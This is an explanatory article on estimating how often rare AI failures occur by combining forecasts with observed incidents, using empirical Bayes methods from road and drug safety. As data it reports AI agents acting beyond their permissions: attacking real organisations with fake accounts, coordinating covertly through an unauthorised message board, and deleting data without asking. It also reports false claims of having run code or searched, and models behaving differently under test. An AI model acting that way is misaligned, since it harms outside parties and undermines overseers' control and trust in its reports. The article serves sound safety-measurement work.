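# Estimating how often rare AI failures occur by combining predictions with observed incidents

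## The problem and the statistics it needs

Some AI failures are so rare that a month of heavy use produces only a handful. The two sources for estimating how often such a failure happens are a forecast made before release and the few incidents recorded since, and both are poor. Empirical Bayes estimation is a statistical method that averages the two, weighting each according to how accurate earlier forecasts were. Road-safety engineers and drug regulators have relied on it for decades.

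In an invented example, a developer predicts that about 4 times a month, a new chatbot will claim to have run code that it never ran. In the first month, reviewers find 12 such claims. If the model and the amount of usage stay the same, how many should the developer expect next month?

Sticking with 4 means ignoring the month's evidence, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. If the long-run monthly average were 4, a month with 12 or more would occur about once in 1,100 months. Forecasts of this kind have been off by that much or more. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports forecasts of failure rates made by deployment simulation, which replays past user conversations through an unreleased model. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. For one behaviour, "calculator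 hacking", the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the rate measured afterwards was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

Answering 12 is no better, because one month is a small sample. A failure that averages 9 a month will still produce 12 or more in about one month out of five. The developer is probably also asking about this failure, out of the dozens it tracks, because its count was high, and failures picked for a high count tend to have a lower one the next time (regression to the mean). The forecast, even if wrong, also contained some information. The answer should therefore lie between 4 and 12. Where it lies depends on how far such forecasts usually miss, which the developer can't know without a record of past misses.

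### Rates and counts

The 12 is an observed count, the number of failure events that reviewers recorded over some amount of use. The developer wants to know the failure rate, which is the number of events to expect per unit of use in the long run. Exposure is the amount of use, measured in whatever unit gives the failure a chance to occur, such as assistant replies, agent runs or miles driven. Multiplying the rate by the exposure gives the expected count. At the rate of 35.2 per 100,000 that OpenAI measured, we should expect 3,520 events a month from a service that sends ten million replies and three or four from one that sends ten thousand, even though the model is equally prone to the failure in both.

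A rate cannot be observed directly. *Empirical Bayes Approach to the Estimation of "Unsafety"* (Hauer, 1990), a report for the US Federal Highway Administration, defines the danger of a road junction or a driver as the long-run average that would result if the traffic, the driver's age and everything else that matters stayed constant. Since they don't, an analyst has to estimate that average from what did happen, which involves a good deal of luck.

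### How much luck: the Poisson distribution

Suppose a model sends 400,000 replies a month and each one has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing the failure, independently of all the others. The expected count is 4. Actual months will scatter around 4, and the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count:

P(x) = e^(−μ) · μ^x / x!

Here μ is the expected count and x is the observed count. The binomial distribution, which describes coin tosses, approaches this formula when there are very many tosses and each is very unlikely to succeed. The number of successes in n tosses, each with probability p, has mean np and variance np(1 − p). When p is 1 in 100,000, 1 − p is almost 1, so the variance is almost equal to the mean. For a Poisson count the two are exactly equal, so the standard deviation is √μ.

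This makes the scatter easy to work out.

- With an expected count of 1, the standard deviation is also 1. Some 37% of months show no event at all and 8% show three or more, so a developer could see nothing in March and three failures in April from a model whose behaviour never changed.
- With an expected count of 4, the standard deviation is 2, and 96% of months fall between 1 and 8.
- With an expected count of 100, it is 10, and about 96% of months fall between 80 and 120.

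As the count rises, the scatter grows in absolute terms but shrinks relative to the count, from 100% to 50% to 10%. Halving the relative scatter takes four times as many events. The raw count is therefore a good estimate for common failures, and no more sophisticated method is needed. It is a poor estimate when few failures have been observed, and it is worst when none have, because it then gives an estimated rate of zero. Hauer gives the example of a Mr. Smith, aged 22, who had no accidents in 1984. He still had some chance of a driving accident, as everyone who drives does.

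### More scatter than luck explains

The Poisson distribution describes one case with one fixed rate. Counts across many cases nearly always vary more than it allows, and statisticians call the excess variation overdispersion. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes* gives the example of a European car insurer whose 9,461 customers averaged 0.21 claims each in one year. If all of them had been equally risky drivers, the Poisson formula would predict fewer than one customer with four or more claims, but 23 customers had that many.

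The natural explanation is that some people drive worse than others, so each customer's claims follow a Poisson distribution with that customer's own rate. The variance of the counts across customers is then the mean count, which is the Poisson part, plus the variance of the true rates. An analyst can therefore estimate how much the true rates vary, without observing any of them, by subtracting the mean count from the variance of the counts.

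Hauer does this for about 10,000 American rail crossings with similar traffic and the same warning signs. In 1980 they averaged 0.0181 accidents each, with a variance of 0.0199. The square root of the difference, 0.042, estimates the standard deviation of the crossings' true accident rates. It is more than twice the average rate, so crossings that seem alike differ greatly in how dangerous they are. If all the crossings had the same true rate, two accidents at one of them would be bad luck, and the group average would still be the best estimate for that crossing. The more the true rates differ, the more weight a crossing's own record should get.

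Part of the excess variance can come from differences in exposure. Kolomiiets (2026), in *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements*, analysed 27,079 American runway incursions (aircraft, vehicles or people on a runway where they should not have been) and found an index of dispersion (variance divided by mean, 1 for a Poisson count) of 8.61. Busy airports have more incursions, but even after adjusting for traffic, an airport one standard deviation above the average had 2.84 times the national rate.

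Event counts can vary because the underlying rates differ or because one event changes the chance of another. *Empirical Bayes Methods in Road Safety Research* (Vogelesang, 1997) begins its history of accident statistics with a 1919 study by Greenwood and Woods of accidents among women in a munitions factory. Some workers might have been more liable to accidents from the start, or one accident might have changed a worker's chance of another by making her nervous or more careful. Unequal liability fitted the data best. Dependence between events still matters for AI failures, because one prompt circulating among users can cause dozens of related failures, and a method that treats each as separate evidence will give the count too much weight.

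### Prior and posterior

To handle the unequal rates, Bayesian statistics starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible rate before the count is seen. Bayes' rule then multiplies each rate's prior probability by the probability of the observed count under that rate, and rescales the products to sum to one. The result is the posterior distribution.

As an invented example, suppose nine in ten failures of some type have a rate of 1 a month and one in ten has a rate of 5, so the prior average is 1.4. A new failure of this type occurs 3 times in its first month. A count of 3 has probability 0.061 under the low rate and 0.140 under the high one. Multiplying these by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.055 and 0.014. Rescaling the results to sum to 1 raises the chance that this is a high-rate failure from 10% to 20%. The posterior average is 1.8 a month, still well below the observed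 3, because low-rate failures are so much more common that they produce most counts of 3.

All of this rests on the nine in ten and the one in ten, and a real developer does not have those figures.

### What makes it empirical

Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from data on many similar cases, rather than setting it by judgement as older Bayesians did. In *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956), Herbert Robbins supposed that the same estimation problem recurs with a fixed but unknown prior. For Poisson counts, he found that the estimate can be calculated without knowing the prior.

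The argument is short. The posterior average for a case with count x is a fraction. Its bottom is the overall probability of seeing count x, averaged across all the rates in the population. Its top is the same average with each term multiplied by the rate. But multiplying the Poisson probability of x by the rate gives exactly (x + 1) times the Poisson probability of x + 1, as one can check from the formula above. So the top is (x + 1) times the overall probability of seeing x + 1, and both of these are quantities that anyone with enough cases can simply count:

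estimated rate = (x + 1) × (cases with count x + 1) / (cases with count x)

In the insurer's data, 7,840 customers made no claims, 1,317 made one and 239 made two. A customer with no claims in one year therefore gets an estimate of 1,317/7,840, or 0.168, claims for the next year, and a customer with one claim gets 2 × 239/1,317, or 0.363. The first estimate is above the customer's raw count of zero and the second is below the raw count of one. Calculating them doesn't require guessing a prior.

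The formula is unreliable unless there are plenty of cases at every count. Four customers made five claims each and four made six, so the estimate for customers with five claims is 6.0, while the estimate for those with six is only 1.75. The usual remedy is to assume that the true rates follow a smooth curve, the gamma distribution, and fit it to all the counts together. This lowers the estimate for five claims to a plausible 1.34. Robbins calculated that when such a prior has a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, the Bayes estimate has one eleventh of the raw count's expected squared error. That figure assumes the prior is known, so an estimated prior will do somewhat worse.

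### From theory to roads and drugs

According to Zhang's *Compound Decision Theory and Empirical Bayes Methods* (2003), Robbins laid the groundwork for empirical Bayes at a Berkeley symposium in 1950. A National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024) dates his work on it to between 1951 and 1956. R. A. Fisher had already used a gamma prior in much the same way on butterfly counts in the 1940s, and actuaries had similar formulas. After Robbins, the idea spread slowly, mostly because suitable data were lacking.

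Road safety researchers had the data to combine predictions with observed accidents. Vogelesang credits a 1981 paper by Abbess, Jarrett and Wright, along with a long series of papers by Hauer and his colleagues from 1980 on, with starting much of the research. Hauer argues that a place's traits and its accident record are both clues to how dangerous it is, so ignoring either wastes information. In one of his examples, a rail crossing was expected to have 0.12 accidents in five years based on its traffic and layout, but it had 2. His combined estimate is 0.48, which is four times the prediction but still far below the observed count.

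Drug safety followed in 1999 with William DuMouchel's *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables*, which arranged the US Food and Drug Administration's reports of suspected side effects in a grid of 1,398 drugs by 952 adverse events. The counts totaled 4.9 million, but most cells held a 0 or a 1. For each cell, DuMouchel computed the count expected if the drug and event were unrelated, then looked for cells with counts well above it. The FDA now uses his method routinely, and its white paper on data mining shows why the raw ratio of observed to expected counts is inadequate. A single report can produce a ratio of 10,000, which the method reduces to nearly 1.

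Language models now have both ingredients as well, but nobody seems to have published a combination of the two.

| Field | Prediction | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Road safety | Accidents expected from a site's traffic and layout, by a statistical model fitted to many sites | Accidents on record at that site |
| Drug safety | Reports expected if the drug and the event were unrelated | Reports that name both |
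| Language models | Failures expected from a forecast made before release | Failures that reviewers or automated graders find in real use |

Dennis Lindley, a leading Bayesian, used to say that the only thing worse than a frequentist was an empirical Bayesian. In *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) take up his complaint that the method uses the same data twice, once to choose the prior and again to update it, and then treats the chosen prior as if it were certain. This makes the ranges of uncertainty too narrow. How much this matters depends on the number of cases. Polson and colleagues accept that DuMouchel's answers would hardly change under a fully Bayesian treatment, since thousands of cells are enough to estimate the prior precisely. OpenAI's comparison of forecasts with outcomes covers only 60 pairs of a behaviour and a release, so Lindley's complaint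 matters there, and the answer needs to include the uncertainty in the prior.

### What the method assumes

The prior comes from a reference group of cases, which have to resemble the case being estimated. Hauer's example of Mr. Smith, an Ontario driver, shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of group. If the analyst knows only that he drives in Ontario, the estimate is 0.0606 accidents for 1984. It rises to 0.0840 if the analyst knows he is 22, and to 0.1152 if the analyst knows he is also a man. It should fall if he is married, but Ontario kept no record of marital status, so nobody can work out by how much. Hauer concedes that some judgement is unavoidable and that analysts should not pretend otherwise. For a language model, the obvious reference group is the developer's earlier forecasts, made with the same tools for other behaviours and other releases. It is fair to doubt,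 though, whether a forecast about sexual content is much help in judging a forecast of false claims about tools.

The definition of the event must also stay the same. In fiscal year 2008, American aviation authorities adopted a new definition of a runway incursion that included many events previously classed as "surface incidents", so Kolomiiets starts the series there. Combining the data from before and after the change would show a jump in incursions caused by the new definition rather than by greater danger. Williams and colleagues guard against this problem by fixing their automated grader's instructions before release and running the same grader on real traffic afterwards.

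Exposure has to be known, or at least well estimated. The Federal Aviation Administration flags a runway location once it has three incursions in a calendar year, regardless of traffic, and Kolomiiets objects that such a rule selects on noise. The side-effect reports have a worse problem, since the expected count in each cell comes from other reports and not from the number of people who took the drug. The FDA therefore warns against reading the resulting association as a measure of risk. Even with perfect exposure figures, applying an estimate to next month assumes that the rate stays constant. That may well not be true for ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often changed more during one model's life than between that model and the next, though changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) complicate the comparison.

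The developer first sets a rule for counting failures and a measure of exposure. It then makes a forecast, checks how far earlier forecasts missed, and corrects for the error. It must do all this before it can average the 4 and the 12. It can then use that estimate to judge whether a fix worked, whether a rise is more than chance, and what to assume about failures that have not yet happened.

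## Counting failures and measuring exposure

The hypothetical developer's count of 12 false claims of having run code depends on several decisions. If a chatbot repeats the claim in five replies of one conversation, that could count as one failure or five. The developer must also decide whether to count a claim to have tested a program when the chatbot ran only half of it, and whether it matters if the user noticed the false claim at once or went on to use the untested program. Suppose the developer counts each conversation at most once, excludes cases where the chatbot ran part of the program, and includes false claims that misled nobody. Someone using different rules could count 5 or 30 failures in the same transcripts.

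Several counting rules would be reasonable, but the developer has to choose one before reading the transcripts. Afterwards, it is too easy to pick the rule that gives the number they prefer. The forecast has to use the same rule, because a forecast of affected conversations can't be checked against a count of affected replies.

### One set of test runs, many rates

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for dangerous abilities, gave seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent (a model working by itself over many steps) went beyond the exercise and acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake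 Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs. It also reports that in 10 runs whose instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route, the model tried that route 7 times.

These counts give quite different rates, depending on what goes on top of the fraction and what goes underneath.

| What is counted | Number | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
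| Unsanctioned actions, all models | 19 | 122 runs | 15.6 per 100 runs |
| Runs with at least one such action, all models | 10 | 122 runs | 8.2% |
| The same, Mythos 5 only | 9 | 43 runs | 20.9% |
| The same, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 | 35 runs | 2.9% |
| The same, the other five models | 0 | 44 runs | 0% |
| Attempts on the forbidden route, Mythos 5 with faulty instructions | 7 | 10 runs | 70% |
| Runs that caused confirmed harm to outsiders | 0 | 122 runs | 0% |

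The arithmetic is right in every row, but the 8.2% is an average over seven models, weighted by how often AISI happened to test each one. It doesn't describe any model that someone could use, and it would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often.

Anthropic's later analysis produced a still higher figure. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the most serious run from one chosen point in its transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, against 0 to 13% for three other models. Replaying from a dangerous moment is a sensible way to compare models because it makes a rare failure common enough to measure, but it gives the failure rate only among runs that reach that moment. If one run in 50 got that far (an invented figure), Mythos 5 would begin the attack in about 1.7% of all runs.

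### Failures or harms

The last row of the table is zero because the attempts didn't succeed. In the most serious case a human reviewer refused the agent's code. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate the failure from its consequences by writing the expected loss from a decision as a product:

E[loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm, given how far the system acts without human checks (A), and E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm. A company can lower P(H | F, A) without changing the model by adding a reviewer or an off switch.

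For a rare problem, it is usually better to count failures than harms, because failures are more common and their number depends less on who happened to be watching. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, so the absence of harm in 122 runs would be a poor reason to expect none in the next 122. Estimating the rate of harm still requires an estimate of how often failures lead to harm, so developers should record what happened after each failure as well as the failure itself.

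### Exposure and the observation window

A unit of exposure is good if doubling the exposure doubles the expected number of failures. Agent runs meet this test only if they are similar in length. An agent that works for five hours has more chances to go wrong than one that works for ten minutes, so a developer whose customers are moving to longer tasks would do better to count hours or steps rather than runs.

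The unit should also exclude use in which the failure could not have occurred. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model reached the open internet and got into a real organisation's systems. That is 2.1 per 100,000 runs. AISI's rate of 8.2% is 8,200 affected runs per 100,000, nearly 4,000 times as high.

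Differences between the models may explain very little of that gap. Anthropic counted only successful intrusions, while AISI also counted attempts. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic meant its runs to be offline and a misconfiguration opened the connection. A run with no connection can't produce this failure, however the model behaves, so it adds nothing to the exposure. If only 300 (again an invented figure) of the 141,006 runs had a working connection, the rate per connected run would be 1%.

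The observation window, the period over which the developer counts failures, has to allow for late discoveries. The behaviour that AISI reported began on 25 July, but its security monitoring flagged it only on the 28th, so a count closed on the 27th would have shown no failures.

AISI then ended all the runs within an hour. That was plainly right for safety, but stopping because of a failure biases the estimated rate upward. Suppose failures arrive independently at a constant rate λ and counting stops at the nth one, after time T. The obvious estimate, n/T, averages n/(n − 1) times the true rate, because the average value of 1/T is λ/(n − 1). On average, it is 1.5 times the true rate if counting stops at the third failure and twice the true rate if it stops at the second. Leaving the final failure out of the count, which makes the estimate (n − 1)/T, removes the bias.

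Choosing the time window after the fact to fit the incidents causes the same kind of error, because it leaves out the weeks without incidents on either side. Anthropic has given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to transcripts from outside the window in which its incidents occurred. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for behaviour that it may have missed. Past runs in which an audit finds nothing belong in the denominator if they used the model whose failure rate is being estimated, under similar conditions.

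### Grouping dependent failures

AISI states that its 19 cases "were not separate incidents". Most of them came from one sustained effort by a single agent. According to XenoSpectrum, that agent kept going until it reached its token limit, the maximum amount of text it could process. A higher limit would probably have led to more actions in the same run, raising the count without any change to the model.

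The remedy is to group related failures into clusters and count the clusters. Suppose clusters occur independently, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution with mean ν, and each contains a random number S of failures. The total number of failures then has mean ν·E[S] and variance ν·E[S²], so the variance is E[S²]/E[S] times the mean. This ratio is 1 if every cluster contains exactly one failure, as for a Poisson count, and greater than 1 otherwise.

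Suppose that one Mythos 5 run accounted for nine of its 17 actions and the other eight runs for one each. (The totals are AISI's, but the split is invented.) With the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol, both in one run, the squared cluster sizes add up to 81 + 8 + 4 = 93. The standard deviation of the count of actions is then about √93, or 9.6, compared with √19, or 4.4, from the Poisson formula. The 19 actions therefore carry about as much information as four independent events. Counting the 10 runs instead reduces the relative error from 51% to 32%, even though the count is smaller.

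Even the 10 runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. If this connected all nine Mythos 5 runs, the 10 runs form only two clusters. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a more extreme case in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board they had no permission to use and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. Treating each participating agent as a separate failure would count one event many times.

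When failures can spread from one run to another, a run is not a reliable unit of exposure. AISI traced its incident to a single evaluation, so counting by evaluation gives one affected evaluation out of however many AISI has carried out under similar conditions.

Two failures belong to the same event if one made the other more likely or if the same trigger caused both, such as a prompt that users are sharing. Coming from the same model isn't enough, because that rule would merge all of the model's failures into one event. Nor is it enough that the model is prone to that failure, because the developer is trying to estimate how prone it is.

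Grouping actions into clusters hides the difference between a brief lapse and a three-day campaign, so the developer should also record the average cluster size. If each affected run counts as one cluster, AISI's runs had 0.082 clusters per run and 1.9 actions per cluster, which multiply to the 0.156 actions per run.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

Nobody can read ten million replies a month, so an automated grader usually does the counting, and it makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it leaves alone. The flags therefore consist of the real failures it catches and the harmless replies it flags by mistake:

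observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

When failures are rare, a grader that wrongly flags even a tiny fraction of harmless replies can produce as many false flags as correct ones, because harmless replies outnumber real failures by tens of thousands to one. A good grader's mistakes hardly matter for a behaviour found in a third of all replies.

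Suppose a grader catches every failure and wrongly flags 5 in every 100,000 harmless replies, a specificity of 99.995%. If the true failure rate is also 5 per 100,000, the grader flags 10 replies per 100,000, and half of those flags are false despite the high specificity. The correction gives (0.00010 + 0.99995 − 1) / (1 + 0.99995 − 1), which is 0.00005, or 5 per 100,000. If the grader also missed a fifth of the failures, it would flag 9 replies per 100,000, and the correction would again give 4 / 0.8 = 5 per 100,000.

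Uncorrected false alarms make an improvement look smaller than it is. If a fix cuts the true rate from 5 per 100,000 to 1, the grader that catches every failure still raises 5 false alarms per 100,000, so its flags fall from 10 to 6. The developer sees a 40% reduction when the real one is 80%. Williams and colleagues run the same grader before and after release, which keeps the forecast and outcome comparable but leaves the false alarms in both.

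The formula requires a more accurate estimate of specificity than almost any developer has. With 10 flags per 100,000 replies, a specificity of 99.998% implies a true rate of 8 per 100,000, while 99.992% implies a true rate of 2. To measure a false-alarm rate of 5 per 100,000 to within about 20%, the developer would need about 25 false alarms, and so about 500,000 replies already known to be harmless.

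It is much cheaper to have people check the flags. The share of flags that turn out to be real is called the grader's precision, and it leads to the same answer by another route:

true rate = observed rate × precision / sensitivity

If reviewers read 200 flags and find that half are real, they know the precision to within about 3.5 percentage points, so they can estimate the true rate at 5 per 100,000, give or take 0.35. But precision changes whenever the true rate does, so reviewers have to check a fresh sample of flags in every period. After the fix, only one flag in six is real, and a developer who still used the old 50% would estimate 3 failures per 100,000, which is three times the true rate.

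Sensitivity is harder to estimate because the missed failures are among the replies nobody reviewed. If failures occur 5 times per 100,000 replies and the grader misses a fifth of them, only about one in 100,000 unflagged replies contains a failure. Developers can plant known failures and count how many the grader catches, though planted failures may be easier to detect than natural ones.

The correction also adds noise. If 100,000 replies produce 10 flags and 5 false alarms are expected, the estimate is 5 real failures, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, compared with 2.2 if there were no false alarms. In a month with only 3 flags, the formula gives −2. The true number can't be negative, so this result is best read as meaning that all 3 flags could have been false alarms.

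### Correcting a whole collection of incidents

Lambros and Wilson (2026) apply this kind of correction to public reports in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. OWASP publishes lists of software security risks, and Lambros and Wilson lead its list for language models. They checked whether the experts' ranking of 20 candidate risks agreed with recorded incidents. They collected 6,639 usable reports, 6,297 from databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from AIAAIC, which catalogues harms and controversies involving AI. Three language models sorted the reports into categories.

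The sorting's precision, meaning the share of reports placed in a category that belonged there, varied widely. It was 93% for prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions) and 13% for attacks on the numerical indexes that many systems use to look up documents.

Lambros and Wilson treat each category's count as a noisy measurement of an unknown true rate. Their model corrects the count for precision and recall (also called sensitivity) and uses a negative binomial distribution, which allows more scatter than the Poisson. Because the results include the uncertainty about precision and recall, many categories have a range of ten or more possible ranks.

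Ignoring uncertainty, such a correction multiplies the count by precision and divides it by recall. For example, a hundred reports at 13% precision contain 13 real ones, and if the models had found half of all the real ones (a recall made up for illustration), the true number would be 26. Poor precision therefore lowers the estimate, and poor recall raises it. The paper is muddled on this point. In one place it says that low-precision categories get "large upward corrections" because much of their count is noise, but noise is a reason to correct downward.

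The reliability of the corrected figures depends on which inputs the authors measured. For the security reports, they measured precision with 323 hand checks and another 1,200 incidents that one reviewer, the project's author, labelled. The reviewer's initial labels, made without seeing the models' votes, disagreed with the models' consensus 75% of the time. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that with only one reviewer, they cannot tell whether another person would have agreed.

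They had no measurements of precision for the 342 AIAAIC reports, so they assumed that every value from 0 to 100% was equally likely. They also had no measured recall for these reports in 16 of the 20 categories, so they used a prior with an average of about 1%. They describe this prior as conservative, but it is still a strong assumption. Ninety percent of it lies between about 0.05% and 2.9%, so one correctly sorted report could represent from 34 to about 2,000 incidents.

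This affects the study's most striking disagreement, in which misinformation ranks second among the 20 risks in the incident data but thirteenth in the experts' ranking. The study cautions that the high ranking depends on the AIAAIC reports, whose precision nobody measured. The classifier behind the original counts also never returned "none of these", although about 38% of the reviewer's 1,200 incidents belonged in no category. Adjusting for recall can't correct this, because the classifier never uses that category.

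The authors then combined the two rankings, giving the expert vote a weight of 0.75 and the incidents 0.25. This resembles averaging a forecast and a count, except that they chose the weights by judgement rather than from each source's past accuracy.

### Under-reporting and missing denominators

Adjusting for classifier error cannot account for incidents that never reached a database. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 cases of AI agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. METR drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which someone compiling news reports could not have seen. It now wants companies to log such incidents systematically. Organisations can also miss failures in their own systems. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch its evaluation as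 it ran, and noticed its incident because general security monitoring picked up odd network traffic.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which draws on Stanford's 2026 AI Index. This 55% rise is too large to be Poisson scatter if the incidents were independent. A rise in reported harms could mean that systems fail more often, that reporting or detection has improved, or that people use AI more (Santoro, 2026, *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*).

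The number of recorded incidents is the amount of use, times the incidents per unit of use, times the share of incidents that reach the database. We know only the product. The table below shows what the rise from 233 to 362 recorded incidents would imply about the incidents per unit of use, under invented assumptions about the amount of use and the share recorded.

| Change in use | Change in share recorded | Implied change in incidents per unit of use |
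|---|---|---|
| None | None | Up 55% |
| Doubled | None | Down 22% |
| None | Up by half | Up 4% |
| Doubled | Up by half | Down 48% |

More incidents entered the database, so anyone who has to review them has more work. But the totals can't show whether AI became more or less dangerous to use. A law requiring companies to report incidents would probably raise the count in its first year even if every system had become safer.

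Incident counts depend heavily on a database's rules for inclusion. The OECD's monitor has recently averaged more than 300 incidents a month, and in one month at the start of 2026 it reached 435, more than the AI Incident Database's total for all of 2025. Either series could help track a trend if its rules and sources stayed the same, but neither provides a rate.

Calculating a failure rate requires a measure of exposure as well as a count of failures. Santoro considers self-driving cars the one area of AI where this problem is largely solved, because regulators can obtain both crash counts and miles driven. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI influences.

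In hospitals, Santoro suggests the denominator could be every output the AI produces, every clinical decision in which a clinician responds to its recommendation, or every patient encounter in which it is active. Suppose a hospital has 12 adverse events in 1,000 encounters, which involved 5,000 such decisions and 200,000 outputs (all invented figures). The rate is 1.2% per encounter, 0.24% per decision, or 6 per 100,000 outputs. If the vendor then doubled the number of background outputs, the rate per output would halve, but no patient would be safer. Decisions seem to be the best choice because they are where the AI can affect care, but most hospital record systems don't log them. Even a perfectly measured rate per decision wouldn't show that the AI caused the adverse events. For that, researchers would have to compare it with the rate in care given without AI.

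A missing denominator is easy to overlook when the arithmetic looks careful. Srivastava and Sah apply their formula to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing faulty software. They assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 0.9 probability that a failure leads to harm, and conclude that the firm's chance of failure was about 0.98 per software deployment. But $440 million is the loss from a single day, and the formula requires the average loss over all the firm's deployments, including those that went smoothly. Estimating how often deployments failed requires dividing the number of failures by the number of deployments, which cannot be inferred from the size of a single loss.

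A chatbot's developer is nearly as well placed to count failures and measure exposure as a regulator of self-driving cars, because its servers can log every reply. Outsiders usually have to rely on what the developer publishes, and companies are publishing less. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI developers disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Disclosure about what happens to models after release was among the weak areas.

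## Predicting how often a failure will occur

The developer can arrive at its forecast of 4 false claims a month in three ways. The simplest is to assume that the new model will make such claims as often as the model it replaces, for example in 1 reply per 100,000. The developer can also run the new model on difficult test prompts and convert the score into a rate, or replay real conversations through the new model and count the failures. Williams and colleagues compared all three methods for GPT-5.4 and found that the simplest did about as well as the most elaborate on the measure they had chosen in advance.

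### The previous model's rate

An earlier model's recorded failure rates already reflect real users, working tools, the system prompt and the grader's usual mistakes, all of which a test has to imitate. These rates are also often close to the next model's. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of 9 of the 20 behaviours OpenAI tracked changed by a factor of less than 1.5.

An earlier model's record does not help predict a failure that first appears in the new model. For example, GPT-5's record contained no cases of calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. In this failure, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

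If the previous count is zero, a forecast of zero would rule the failure out. Williams and colleagues therefore add half a failure to the count K and one reply to the total N, which makes the forecast (K + ½)/(N + 1). With no failures in 200,000 replies, the forecast is 0.25 per 100,000. The formula gives the posterior average under Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice that adds very little information.

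### Converting test scores into rates

OpenAI's test set, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, so models fail on it far more often than in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the harassment prompts, but only 0.063% of its real replies contained harassment. To turn one figure into the other, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category of disallowed content:

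log(real rate) = α · log(test failure rate) + β

The slope α measures how strongly the real rate changes with the test score. If α is 1, a model that fails the test twice as often will fail twice as often in real use. If α is 0.5, its real rate will be 41% higher.

The weakness is that Williams and colleagues had only three earlier models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2) to fit each line to, and each line has two unknowns. For help with non-violent crime, those models had failed on between 7.7% and 16.3% of the test prompts. GPT-5.4 failed on none, so the forecast required extending the line far below any earlier score. The forecast was 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 11.4. For extremism, every model scored zero on the test, so the scores could not distinguish between models whose real rates ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000.

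Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into real use and evaluations. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with 99 to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests such as coding exercises and exam questions. This is a problem for tests that researchers write, but it doesn't count directly against Challenging Prompts, which real users wrote.

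Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how they are being overseen. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, but those with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. Test scores therefore seem more useful for ranking models than for estimating their failure rates.

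### What road engineers do

Road engineers also fit lines on a log scale, but to many sites at once. A typical equation for a stretch of road is:

expected crashes = length × e^β₀ × traffic^β₁ × e^(β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …)

The x's are features such as lane width, curvature or the presence of lighting, and the β's come from the crash records of all the sites together. If β₁ were 0.8 (an invented value), doubling the traffic would multiply crashes by 2^0.8, or 1.74, so each driver would be slightly safer on the busier road. The equation can predict crashes even on a new road, because it uses what happened on similar roads. Hauer made this kind of prediction for the rail crossing.

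For an AI system, the number of replies or hours of agent work would replace length and traffic. Some features would describe the model, such as its test scores and its predecessor's failure rate. Others would describe its use, such as how many conversations involve tools, how long the tasks are and what the system prompt says.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) suggests that a coding agent's failure rate depends on its reasoning setting and system prompt. In simulations of OpenAI's internal coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI suspects this is partly because the model is more persistent at the highest reasoning settings, and it saw stronger effects when system prompts emphasised persistence. A developer whose customers use such settings or prompts should expect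 a higher failure rate than one whose customers don't.

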